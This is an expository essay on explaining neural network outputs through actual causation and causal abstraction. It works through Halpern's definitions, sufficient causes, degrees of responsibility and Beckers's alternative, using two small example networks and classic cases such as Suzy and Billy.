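# Explaining neural network outputs by actual causes and causal abstraction

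## What is being asked when we ask why a network gave an output?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier units by fixed weights, adds them up and passes on a simple function of the sum. A causal explanation of an output identifies the part of the input, or the values of certain units, that made the network produce it. The theory of actual causation gives conditions under which one particular event caused another. A second theory, causal abstraction, gives conditions under which a small causal model correctly describes a much larger one. Explanations matter most to the overseer, the person or computer system that has to judge the output. An overseer might be a doctor who reads "no tumor" on a screen, or an engineer who must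 decide whether a model is fit for release.

People ask why a neural network gave an output even though engineers can read every weight, log every intermediate value for any input, and overwrite any of those values and run the rest of the computation again. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that nobody can do this with the weather, a brain or an economy. They grant that no causal fact about such a network is hidden from us at the level of weights and activations. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe this as something of a paradox, because a teacher can walk a class through the operations one by one and still leave no one able to say whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

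Their example is a network with three hidden units that adds three numbers and never makes a mistake. The walk-through lists every multiplication but doesn't show whether the network first adds two of the numbers and then adds the third. Geiger and colleagues report the same problem with a network trained to judge whether two pairs of shapes are alike (both pairs match, or neither does). An obvious algorithm solves the task, but looking at the trained weights gives no insight into whether the network runs it.

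So more data would not help. Even a complete record of the computation doesn't show which values the output depended on and which could have been different without affecting it. To find out, the overseer has to ask what would have happened if some value had been different.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. Sewall Wright used such equations in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them their present form. According to *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these equations are now the most popular way to connect causation with claims about what would have happened if things had been different.

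*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) introduces causal models with the example of a forest fire. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes, ML is 1 if an arsonist lights a match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start the fire, the equation is F = max(L, ML); if the fire needs both, it is F = min(L, ML). Some factors stay outside the model, such as the dryness of the wood and the arsonist's motives. A context is a setting of these outside factors. As long as no variable depends on itself through a chain of others, the context gives each variable exactly one value, which can be found by working through the equations in order.

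The equals sign in these equations works like an assignment in a programming language. In X = Y + U, where U comes from outside the model and equals 2, setting Y to 3 makes X equal 5, but setting X to 5 by hand does not change Y. This asymmetry makes the equations causal and lets us define interventions precisely. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant, leave every other equation unchanged and recompute. Halpern and Pearl write (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for the claim that φ holds in model M and context u after someone sets X to x. Such a claim is a counterfactual when X in fact had some other value. For example, suppose that lightning strikes, an arsonist lights a match, and either is enough to burn the forest. The forest still burns if we remove either one, but not if we remove both.

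In a causal graph, the variables are nodes, and an arrow runs from X to Y if there is at least one setting of the other variables in which changing X changes Y. An arrow therefore shows a possible dependence, and in most contexts changing X may make no difference to Y. The graph also omits the equations, which specify how each variable depends on the others. Both versions of the forest fire have the same graph, with arrows from L and ML to F, but their equations differ.

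In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) argue that the modeller chooses the variables of a causal model, and that there need not be an objectively right set. Once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can in principle check them. After a traffic accident, for example, an engineer may build a model around the road design and a sociologist one around the pub near the highway, and both may be right. The equations are unusually easy to check for a neural network, since anyone with the weights can run the intervention, but the choice of variables is just as open.

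### One event, or a general tendency

Halpern's *Actual Causality* distinguishes type causality, which concerns general claims such as "smoking causes cancer", from token or actual causality, which concerns particular events, as in "Willard's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer". The general claim can be true even if the claim about Willard is false. Halpern and Pearl add that questions about type causality are usually forward-looking (could X make a difference to Y?), while questions about actual causality are backward-looking and concern a case whose facts are already known.

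A causal model by itself contains only general knowledge. The equation F = max(L, ML) is equally true of a forest burned by lightning, one burned by an arsonist and one still standing. Halpern and Hitchcock use this to answer the natural worry that defining causes with causal models is circular. The equations give the result of every possible intervention, regardless of what happened, and the definition of an actual cause must then combine them with the facts of one case.

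Explanations of networks can also be about general tendencies or particular cases. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019), an early attempt to treat a network's architecture as a causal model, gives a way to compute the average causal effect of an input neuron on an output neuron. This average is useful to someone who wants to know which inputs tend to matter. An overseer examining a single output wants to know what caused that particular output.

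### Two causal models of the same network

The simplest way to turn a network into a causal model is to treat it as a black box. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, do this for programs that label pictures, following earlier work by Mothilal and colleagues. Their model has one variable for the output and one for each pixel, whose value is the pixel's colour and intensity. Arrows run directly from the pixels to the output, and a single equation represents everything the network does in between. Outside factors determine the pixels' values, so a context amounts to a particular image.

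A variant in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) starts from one picture and sets each pixel variable to 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. The original picture is the context in which every variable is 1. The graph is the same as before, but an intervention now masks a pixel, whereas in the other model it could change the pixel to any colour. The same "why?" question can therefore have different answers in the two models.

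Both assume that the pixels do not act on one another. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* defends this assumption on the grounds that a classifier works on data, not on what the data represent. A cat's ears and tail occur together in nature, but an experimenter can blank out the ears in an image and leave the tail alone. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025; XAI is short for explainable AI) makes the same assumption, but warns that for tables or spectra it is only an approximation and may lead to inaccurate results. Chockler and Halpern themselves suspect that some pixels are causally connected, and note that current tools ignore this. If the question is what the program does with the numbers it receives, independence holds by construction, because anyone can feed it any array of numbers. Independence stops holding when the explanation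 has to guide action in the world the numbers came from. For example, a rise in a loan applicant's salary would probably raise the applicant's savings as well.

We can give every unit its own variable instead of treating the network as a black box. The causal graph is then the network's computational graph. Geiger and colleagues do this for a small network on the shape-matching task, with eight input neurons, hidden layers of eight neurons and two output neurons. Each hidden neuron's equation takes the weighted sum of the previous layer and replaces any negative result with zero. In most networks the computation runs in one direction, so the graph has no loops. Where a network reuses the same units over time, giving each unit a separate variable at each step removes the loops, as Halpern and Pearl suggest for feedback in general.

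Marginalisation reduces the full graph to the black box. It removes a variable and substitutes its equation wherever other equations mention it, so that its parents in the graph connect directly to its children. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts with a graph of all the neurons and removes the hidden layers this way until only inputs and output remain. The smaller model gives the same answer as the full one to every question about changing the inputs, but we cannot use it to ask about a hidden unit.

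### Networks A and B

Two tiny networks show what this removal can lose. Each has three inputs (x1, x2 and x3), two hidden units (h1 and h2) and one output (y), and every value is 0 or 1.

- **Network A:** h1 = x1; h2 = x2 AND x3; y = h1 OR h2.
- **Network B:** h1 = x1; h2 = x2 AND x3 AND NOT h1; y = h1 OR h2.

Ordinary threshold units can compute all of this. The unit h2 switches on when x2 + x3 reaches 2 in Network A, and when x2 + x3 − h1 reaches 2 in Network B. In both networks, y switches on when h1 + h2 reaches 1. The networks' weights therefore differ only in the weight from h1 to h2, which is 0 in Network A and −1 in Network B.

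| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 (both) | h2 in A | h2 in B | y in A | y in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both networks output 1 on the same five of the eight inputs. Their hidden values differ only in the last row.

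The graph of Network A has five arrows, which form two routes that meet only at the output. One runs from x1 through h1 to y, and the other runs from x2 and x3 through h2 to y. Network B adds a sixth arrow, from h1 to h2, which lets the first route switch off the second. This arrow has an effect only when x2 and x3 are both 1. Without the hidden units, Network A becomes y = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), and Network B becomes y = x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND NOT x1), which is true in exactly the same cases. As black boxes, they are the same model, with three arrows from the inputs to y.

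Chockler and Halpern describe an earlier example of Network B's wiring, using two coupled pixels. When the first pixel is on, the second goes dark even if it has power. The classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is lit. In Network B, x2 AND x3 corresponds to the power to the second pixel.

The input to be explained is (1,1,1), on which both networks output 1. The average effects of x1, x2 and x3 are not enough to explain why. If all eight possible inputs are weighted equally, the output is always 1 when x1 is set to 1 and is 1 a quarter of the time when x1 is set to 0, so x1 has an average effect of 3/4. x2 and x3 each have an average effect of 1/4. Yet on (1,1,1), changing any one of the three alone leaves the output at 1.

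Suppose we intervene inside the networks by setting h1 to 0 on this input. x1 stays at 1, because an intervention has no effect on what comes before it. In Network A, h2 was already 1, and the output remains 1. In Network B, h2 was 0 because h1 suppressed it, so setting h1 to 0 switches h2 on, which keeps the output at 1. The output is the same in both networks, but in Network B the second route became active only because of the intervention.

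An overseer who wants to know why the output was 1 therefore has two tasks. The first is to define what counts as a cause in a given graph. Roughly, a cause is a smallest set of facts whose change would have changed the output, but Network B shows that "would have changed" must be defined carefully when a second route can produce the same output if the first fails. The second task is to find the right graph. Networks A and B are each defined by three equations, so their graphs are already known. But the computational graph of a network with billions of weights is too large for anyone to understand, and testing its inputs and outputs cannot show whether it works like A or like B. The overseer of such a network needs a simpler causal model and a reason to believe that the model describes what the network computes.

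## When is part of the input, or a neuron's value, a cause of the output?

Lawyers test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. We can apply the same test to a network by changing one input, running the network again and checking whether the output changes. On the input (1,0,0), changing x1 to 0 turns the output of Network A from 1 to 0, so x1 passes the test.

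On (1,1,1), no single input passes the but-for test, because in Network A each of the two routes keeps the output on when the other fails. If the but-for test defined causation, none of the three inputs would be a cause of the output.

Changing several inputs at once fixes the test for Network A but not for Network B. Setting x1 and x2 to 0 together turns the output off, and so does setting x1 and x3 to 0. This gives the right answer for Network A. But the test still uses only the inputs and the output, so it must give the same answer for Network B, where h2 was off the whole time. To tell the two networks apart, a definition has to use the values inside them.

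### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

A standard example in the philosophy of causation has the same structure as Network B. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not. Yet Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, since the bottle would have shattered without it.

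Suppose our model has only three variables: ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters). The equation BS = ST OR BT treats the two children alike, so nothing in this model can favour Suzy. Halpern and Pearl therefore added two more variables, SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits it), with these equations:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT AND NOT SH
- BS = SH OR BH

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. (Chockler and Halpern use the same story, but their printed text has two slips: BH appears in its own equation where SH should be, and the variable they hold at 0 appears as BT.)

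Both children threw, so SH was 1 and BH was 0. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) explain how these facts distinguish the two throws. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we hold BH at 0 when we take away Suzy's throw. The bottle then stays whole, so Suzy's throw was a cause. The same argument for Billy would require taking away his throw while holding SH at 0. But SH was 1, and if we hold it at 1, the bottle shatters whatever Billy does.

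Halpern and Pass admit that holding BH at 0 seems somewhat ad hoc at first, but defend it with a case where people already reason this way. Suppose that an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Someone who considers the salary route legitimate may want to know gender's effect through salary alone. To find it, we change gender and hold perceived reliability at its actual value. Holding BH at 0 likewise isolates the effect that Suzy's throw has through her own rock.

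### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, built his definition on this idea. In the statement below, X is one variable or several, x gives their actual values, and φ is the outcome, such as y = 1. X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold:

- AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
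- AC2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables (possibly empty) whose actual values are w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. If we change X and hold the variables in W at the values they actually had, the outcome does not happen.
- AC3. No strict subset of X satisfies AC2. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant facts from causes. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also have caused it. When a cause consists of several facts, Halpern calls each one part of a cause, and he observes that what we ordinarily call causes are often such parts. For example, if lightning and an arsonist's match both occurred and each was enough to burn a forest, the actual cause is the two together, and the lightning is part of it.

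Two older versions of the definition, which Halpern developed with Pearl, let us set the variables in W to values they never had. For example, we could suppose that Billy did not throw. This makes it easy to show that Suzy's throw was a cause, but the same reasoning would make Billy's throw a cause too. The older versions therefore had a further condition, which is roughly that the outcome must still happen under the supposed circumstances when X has its actual value, even if we also return other variables to their actual values. Philosophers kept finding counterexamples, and defenders answered them with extra variables or assumptions about what is normal. Under the modified definition, the further condition holds automatically because setting X and W to their actual values changes nothing. The modified definition is also stricter, in that anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause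 under both older versions.

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that this definition, or any other, is the right one. He thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

### The causes in Networks A and B

We now compute the causes of the output on (1,1,1). The context fixes the three inputs. We first look for causes made up of inputs, though W may contain hidden units.

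In Network A, h1 and h2 are both 1. Changing x1 alone fails AC2 because x1 has no effect on h2, which stays on whichever variables we hold at their actual values. Changing x2, x3 or both fails because h1 stays on. Changing x1 and x2 turns both hidden units off, so {x1, x2} satisfies AC2, and AC3 holds because neither input satisfies AC2 alone. The same goes for {x1, x3}. These are the only two actual causes among the inputs, so all three inputs are part of a cause.

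In Network B, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. If we set x1 to 0 and hold h2 at its actual value of 0, h1 and the output both become 0, so x1 alone is an actual cause. Changing x1 and x2 together also turns the output off, but AC3 rejects this pair because changing x1 is enough. Changing x2 and x3 without x1 never turns the output off, since h1 remains on. The only actual cause among the inputs is therefore {x1}, and neither x2 nor x3 is part of a cause. In the story, x1 corresponds to Suzy's throw, h1 to her rock hitting the bottle, x2 AND x3 to Billy's throw, and h2 to his rock hitting it.

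The definition applies to a neuron's value in the same way as to an input. In Network A, neither hidden unit is a cause by itself, but {h1, h2} is, because turning both off makes the output 0. In Network B, h1 = 1 is a cause by itself, again with h2 held at 0. A cause can also combine an input with a hidden unit, as {x1, h2} does in Network A.

The networks have different causes only on (1,1,1), as we should expect, since their hidden values differ only there. On the other four inputs that give an output of 1, x1 passes the but-for test in both networks if it is on, and x2 and x3 each pass it in both networks on (0,1,1).

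The argument for x1 in Network B relies on an unusual state. No input produces x1 = 0, x2 = x3 = 1 and h2 = 0, because with h1 off, the equation for h2 would set it to 1. An engineer can create that state only by overwriting h2. Someone who thinks an explanation should consider only states that some input can produce will find this argument weaker than a plain but-for test.

### Sufficient causes

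Besides actual causes, an overseer often wants a set of facts that secures the output, whatever the rest of the input is. Chockler and Halpern take their definition of this from Halpern's *Actual Causality*. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in model M and context u if four conditions hold:

- SC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Both actually happened, as in AC1.
- SC2. Some fact X₁ = x₁ in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ in (M, u): there is a possibly empty set of further facts Y = y such that X₁ = x₁ and Y = y together are an actual cause.
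- SC3. (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every context u′. Setting X to x secures the outcome in every context.
- SC4. No strict subset of X satisfies SC1, SC2 and SC3.

In Network A on (1,1,1), x1 = 1 is a sufficient cause because setting x1 to 1 gives an output of 1 on all eight inputs, and x1 is part of the actual cause {x1, x2}. Together, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 are another sufficient cause, though neither is sufficient alone. They turn h2 on in every context, and x2 is also part of {x1, x2}.

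In Network B, x1 = 1 is still a sufficient cause. Setting x2 and x3 to 1 still guarantees the output in every context, because h2 comes on if x1 is 0 and h1 is on anyway if x1 is 1. But neither x2 nor x3 is part of an actual cause on this input, so the pair fails SC2 here. On the input (0,1,1), however, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 together are a sufficient cause in both networks.

| Causal model on input (1,1,1) | Actual causes among the inputs | Sufficient causes among the inputs |
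|---|---|---|
| Black box (either network) | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} | {x1} and {x2, x3} |
| Network A with hidden units | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} | {x1} and {x2, x3} |
| Network B with hidden units | {x1} | {x1} |

Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different causes for the same output. For Network B, the black-box model also gives a different answer from the model that includes the hidden units.

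SC2 requires only that one of the facts be *part* of an actual cause, whereas Mothilal and colleagues require some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause itself. Chockler and Halpern object with an election in which three people can vote for a candidate and one vote is enough to win. If A and C vote and B abstains, the actual cause of the win is the votes of A and C together. A's vote is still a good explanation because it guarantees the win. But under the stronger requirement it doesn't count as one, because it is not an actual cause by itself, and only the votes of all three count as an explanation across all contexts. The stronger requirement would likewise rule out both {x1} and {x2, x3} in Network A on (1,1,1).

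SC3 depends on which contexts the model contains. Chockler and Halpern give an example with three arsonists and three contexts. In the first two contexts, one match is enough to burn the forest. Arsonists 1 and 2 each drop one in the first context, and all three drop one in the second. In the third, the fire needs two matches, and arsonists 1 and 3 drop them. Chockler and Halpern present the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 as a sufficient cause in the first two contexts. But the forest burns in all three contexts anyway, so arsonist 1's match satisfies SC3 by itself and the pair fails SC4. The example works if we add a fourth context, in which the fire needs two matches and nobody drops any. Halpern's definition of an explanation makes this dependence explicit by specifying the set of contexts it covers.

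### When sufficiency and minimality are enough

SC2 is the laborious condition to check, because it involves searching through sets of variables to change and sets to hold fixed. Theorem 1 of Chockler and Halpern says when we can skip it. Let S be a set of variables such that:

- (a) the variables in S are causally independent, so that setting some of them never changes the others;
- (b) every combination of values for S occurs in some context;
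- (c) S includes all the parents of the outcome variable, meaning every variable in its equation;
- (d) some setting of S makes the outcome false;
- (e) the proposed cause X is drawn from S.

Then X = x is a sufficient cause exactly when it satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4.

SC2 requires that something in X be part of an actual cause, and the proof finds such a cause. It takes a setting of S that makes the outcome false while changing as few of the actual values as possible. This setting must change something in X, because otherwise X would keep its actual values and SC3 would guarantee the outcome. The changed variables form an actual cause, because changing them makes the outcome false and no smaller change does. Holding other variables fixed cannot produce a smaller cause either, since the variables in S do not affect one another.

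Black-box models of classifiers meet these conditions, because their inputs are independent, can take any combination of values and are the output's only parents. The theorem therefore implies that finding the sufficient causes of the output only requires finding the minimal sufficient sets of inputs. For the black-box model of Network B, these sets are {x1} and {x2, x3}.

When we add Network B's hidden units and keep S as the three inputs, condition (c) fails because the parents of y are now h1 and h2, and neither is in S. The last step of the proof relies on this condition. The smallest changes to the inputs that turn the output off are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, but changing x1 alone is enough if h2 is held at 0. So neither x2 nor x3 is part of an actual cause, and {x2, x3} fails SC2 even though it satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4.

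We could try to restore (c) by letting S be {h1, h2}. In Network B this violates (a), because setting h1 changes h2, and (b), because no input turns both hidden units on. These problems come from the arrow from h1 to h2. In Network A the same choice satisfies all five conditions, so h1 = 1 and h2 = 1 are each sufficient causes. If S is the inputs, (c) fails for Network A too, yet {x2, x3} is still a sufficient cause. A failed condition means only that the theorem gives no guarantee.

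Chockler and Halpern also give an example that doesn't depend on timing or suppression. In a simplified form of their equation, let A = B and C = A OR B, and consider a context where all three are 1. A = 1 guarantees C = 1 in every context and is minimal. But changing B alone makes all three 0, so B = 1 is the actual cause, and A, which only copies B, is not part of any actual cause. Critics of the definition find this structure the hardest to accept.

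### Degrees of responsibility

The definitions so far only determine whether a fact is part of a cause. *Responsibility and blame*, also by Chockler and Halpern, adds a degree of responsibility for the outcome. This degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to reach a situation in which the outcome depends on the fact. If the fact is not a cause, its degree is 0.

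*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates degree of responsibility with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, the result depends on each of the six winning votes, so each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any single vote mattered, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. In a 1001–0 win, each vote has responsibility 1/501. In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's throw has responsibility 1/2 and Billy's has 0.

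On (1,1,1), each input of Network A has responsibility 1/2. The output depends on x1 if we set x2 to 0, and on x2 or x3 if we set x1 to 0. In Network B, x1 has responsibility 1/2, like Suzy's throw, while x2 and x3 have 0, like Billy's. The average effects of the inputs are the same in both networks, and the effect of x1 is three times that of x2 or x3. An overseer who used those averages to explain this output would overrate x1 relative to x2 and x3 in Network A, and would wrongly give x2 and x3 some of the credit in Network B.

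Chockler and Halpern stated this measure for the older definition of a cause, which lets us change other variables as well as hold them fixed. The choice between the older and modified definitions makes no difference here, because the same inputs of these two networks are relevant under both on (1,1,1). Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, the responsibility someone should expect to bear given what they know. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which, the marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

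### The obedient henchman

Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), in their review of Halpern's *Actual Causality*, argue that the modified definition fails as a general account of causation. In their main counterexample, a gang leader orders his henchman, who always obeys, to join him in shooting someone. Both shoot, and either shot would have killed the victim. The equations are HS = GS (the henchman shoots if the leader does) and ED = GS OR HS (the enemy dies if either shoots). The leader's shot passes the but-for test because the henchman would not have fired if the leader hadn't. The henchman's shot fails the test because the leader's shot would still have killed the victim. AC3 rules out the pair of shots as a cause because the leader's shot passes the test alone. The definition therefore does not count the henchman's shot as even part of the cause.

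Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable. They add that it doesn't change if the henchman obeys only with some probability. Whatever that probability is, Halpern's method still gives a probability of zero that his shot was a cause.

The reviewers asked Halpern about the verdict and report that he accepts it. They also concede that it is right for a machine. If one component is stuck at 1 and a second copies it, the repair is to replace the first, which engineers would call the root cause. This concession matters a good deal for neural networks, because nobody is trying to establish a hidden unit's guilt, and an engineer who turns off the copying unit will find that the output has not changed.

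The copying unit is still a serious omission if the overseer wants to know every part of the network that was producing the output at the time. The older definitions include the henchman because they let us suppose that the leader did not shoot. The modified definition leaves the henchman out because it forbids that supposition when the leader did shoot, a rule that also keeps the definition simple.

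In his book, Halpern tries to improve the definition by taking into account what is normal. This is useful for cases such as oxygen, whose presence passes the but-for test for a forest fire. We rarely call it the cause, and an Earth without oxygen is far from normal. In the first version of this idea, the imagined situation that shows something to be a cause must be at least as normal as what actually happened. Rosenberg and Glymour point out that Suzy's throw is then no longer a cause, because showing that it is one requires a situation in which Billy, who never misses, throws and misses with nothing in his way. Halpern answers that this situation is not so abnormal, which they regard as assuming what he needs to show. The same requirement would presumably exclude x1 as a cause in Network B, because showing that it is one requires a state that no input produces.

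A later version ranks imagined situations higher if they take fewer interventions to reach. But holding a variable at its actual value is itself an intervention, so situations that match what happened more closely rank lower. The reviewers conclude that none of the versions handles the henchman example satisfactorily, and that they all do worse than the plain definition on the Suzy and Billy example. They find the plain definition clean and unambiguous, and say it captures our intuitions in some difficult cases. On their evidence, anyone using it to explain networks has good reason to leave normality out.

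The definition also makes causes depend on the choice of model, as Halpern and Pearl concede. In their forest fire example, oxygen is a cause if the model includes it as a variable, but not if it stays in the background. They call this a feature, "not a bug", because it focuses the argument on which model better represents the world. This reply is persuasive for Network B, because the black-box model leaves out a visible weight from h1 to h2. It is less persuasive for a large network, where people may not know which groups of units to treat as variables.

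### Beckers's alternative

In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), the philosopher Sander Beckers takes up an older idea that a cause is a necessary element of a set of facts that is sufficient for the effect. In *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), he arrives at nearly the same definition by asking which explanations are safe to act on.

Beckers gives the example of a bank that grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30 per cent of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan. Beckers calls the income and deposit weakly sufficient because the applicant gets the loan if we set them and leave everything else to run as usual. SC3 uses the same sense of sufficiency. But an applicant who hears that this income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of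 the savings, and the bank would then refuse the loan. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient because they secure the loan whatever values the other variables take.

Beckers defines strong sufficiency, which lies between the two. The chosen facts are strongly sufficient for the outcome if they fix the values of a set of protected variables, including the outcome, whatever happens to everything else. Nobody may interfere with the protected variables, which carry the cause's influence to the outcome. A sufficient explanation consists of the chosen facts and the protected variables. It is good if no other explanation made up of actual facts uses only some of the same facts and protected variables.

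A counterfactual explanation must also give other values for some of the chosen facts that would have guaranteed a different outcome. Beckers shows that this matches Halpern's modified definition of actual causation. He thinks the requirement is too strict, because concise counterfactual explanations are often unavailable. His own definition of an actual cause falls between sufficient and counterfactual explanations. X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause if X = x is part of a good sufficient explanation and no explanation at least as good has x′ in its place. Every counterfactual explanation contains an actual cause in this sense, but an actual cause need not give a counterfactual explanation.

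He illustrates the last requirement with an office fire that sets off the sprinklers, which put the fire out before the building burns down. The fire is sufficient for the building's survival, provided the sprinklers work. But the absence of a fire would also have been sufficient, whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the fire did not cause the building to survive.

On the input (1,1,1), Beckers's definition counts x1, x2 and x3 each as an actual cause of the output in Network A, but only x1 in Network B. In both networks, x1 = 1 fixes h1 at 1, which guarantees the output. In Network A, x2 = 1 and x3 = 1 also guarantee the output, by fixing h2 at 1. They don't fix h2 in Network B, because there h2 also depends on h1, which depends on x1. Halpern's definition picks out the same inputs as Beckers's in each network, but in Network A it counts them as parts of causes rather than as causes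 by themselves.

The two accounts differ on whether the henchman is a cause. His shot is directly sufficient for the death, and not shooting would not have been, so on Beckers's definition he is an actual cause along with his leader. That is the answer Rosenberg and Glymour wanted. But Beckers acknowledges that his definition doesn't guarantee that changing a cause would have changed the outcome. Stopping the henchman alone, for example, would not have saved the victim. An overseer can work directly from Halpern's causes to turn an output off, but would miss the copying unit if they used those causes to find every unit that was enough to produce the output.

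For a black-box model with independent inputs, much of this choice disappears. Beckers proves that weak, strong and direct sufficiency then coincide, and that his actual causes are the parts of good sufficient explanations, which here are the minimal sufficient sets of inputs. He presents this as a warning about how much assuming independence conceals. Like Theorem 1 of Chockler and Halpern, this result means that a method that uses only inputs and outputs can find minimal sufficient sets without settling which account of causation is right.

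## Does the right explanation depend on what the overseer already knows?

A sufficient cause must guarantee the output on every input the network could receive, but an overseer who already knows part of the input may need a much shorter explanation.

Halpern and Pearl define explanations relative to what the person asking already knows, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. In his example, Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but not where Mr Johansson worked, will accept his job as the explanation. Someone who knows about the job but not about asbestos needs to hear how the fibres cause the disease, even though the cause of his illness is the same.

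Gärdenfors judged an explanation by how much more likely it makes the fact it explains, given what the listener already knows. Halpern and Pearl object that a falling barometer would then be an excellent explanation of rain. They still take the listener's knowledge into account, but they require an explanation to name an actual cause. This excludes the barometer, because making it rise would not stop the rain.

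### Explanation relative to a set of contexts

Let K be the set of contexts that someone considers possible. The person knows a fact if it holds in every context in K. Chockler and Halpern use a definition from Halpern's *Actual Causality*, in which X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K in model M if it meets these conditions:

- EX1(a). In every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, some fact in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ.
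- EX1(b). Setting X to x makes φ true in every context in K.
- EX2. No strict subset of X satisfies both parts of EX1.
- EX3. X = x and φ both hold in at least one context in K.

EX1(a) and EX1(b) are conditions SC2 and SC3 for a sufficient cause, applied to the contexts in K.

In Halpern and Pearl's original 2005 version, K contained only contexts in which φ is true, since someone who asks why the forest burned already knows that it did. That version used an older definition of an actual cause and had no condition like EX1(b). It also required that the person not already know the explanation, so X = x had to be false in at least one context in K.

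That last requirement means that some events have no explanation for some people. Suppose a forest has burned and only two arsonists could have dropped a match. If one match was enough, "the first arsonist did it" is an explanation, and so is "the second arsonist did it". If the fire needed two matches, anyone who knows this already knows that both arsonists dropped one, so the fire has no explanation for that person.

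*Explanations of Mathematical Statements* (Halpern, 2025) keeps the requirement as a separate test. An explanation is nontrivial if K contains a context where φ is true and X = x is false.

### What different overseers need to hear

Both networks output 1 on the earlier input (1,1,1). The table lists the true explanations of this case that consist of inputs, for overseers who know different things about the case.

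| What the overseer knows | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the input | x1 = 1; or x2 = 1 with x3 = 1 | x1 = 1 |
| x3 = 1 | x1 = 1; or x2 = 1 | x1 = 1 |
| x1 = 1 | x1 = 1 (trivial); or x2 = 1 with x3 = 1 | x1 = 1 (trivial) |
| The whole input | x1 = 1; or x2 = 1; or x3 = 1 (all trivial) | x1 = 1 (trivial) |

If the overseer knows nothing about the input, K contains all eight inputs, and the explanations in Network A are the two sufficient causes found earlier. If the overseer knows that x3 = 1, K contains only four inputs. Setting x2 to 1 turns h2 on in all four, so x2 = 1 is enough by itself, and EX2 rules out the longer explanation that repeats x3 = 1. The shorter explanation is nontrivial because the output is also 1 on (1,0,1), where x2 is 0.

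In Network B, neither x2 nor x3 appears in any row. As long as everything the overseer believes is true, K contains the actual input, so EX1(a) requires at least one of the cited facts to be part of an actual cause on that input. Learning more can therefore shorten an explanation, but facts that played no part in causing the output still can't explain it on their own.

The last row is awkward because it describes what many overseers can see. A doctor, for example, has the whole scan on the screen. K then has only one member, so EX1(b) holds for any true fact and every explanation is trivial.

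Halpern meets the same difficulty in mathematics. A good explanation of why 4373 is the sum of two squares is that it is a prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. But mathematical facts hold in every possible world, so on the usual account everybody already knows them. Halpern therefore lets K contain "impossible" worlds, such as one where 4373 is not prime, if the person has not ruled them out. A network's output also follows by arithmetic from its weights and input, so the same solution would suit an overseer who knows both but has not done the calculation. Somebody must then argue that K describes this overseer correctly. Halpern warns that a poor choice of K leads to "explanations" that are useless to the person who receives them.

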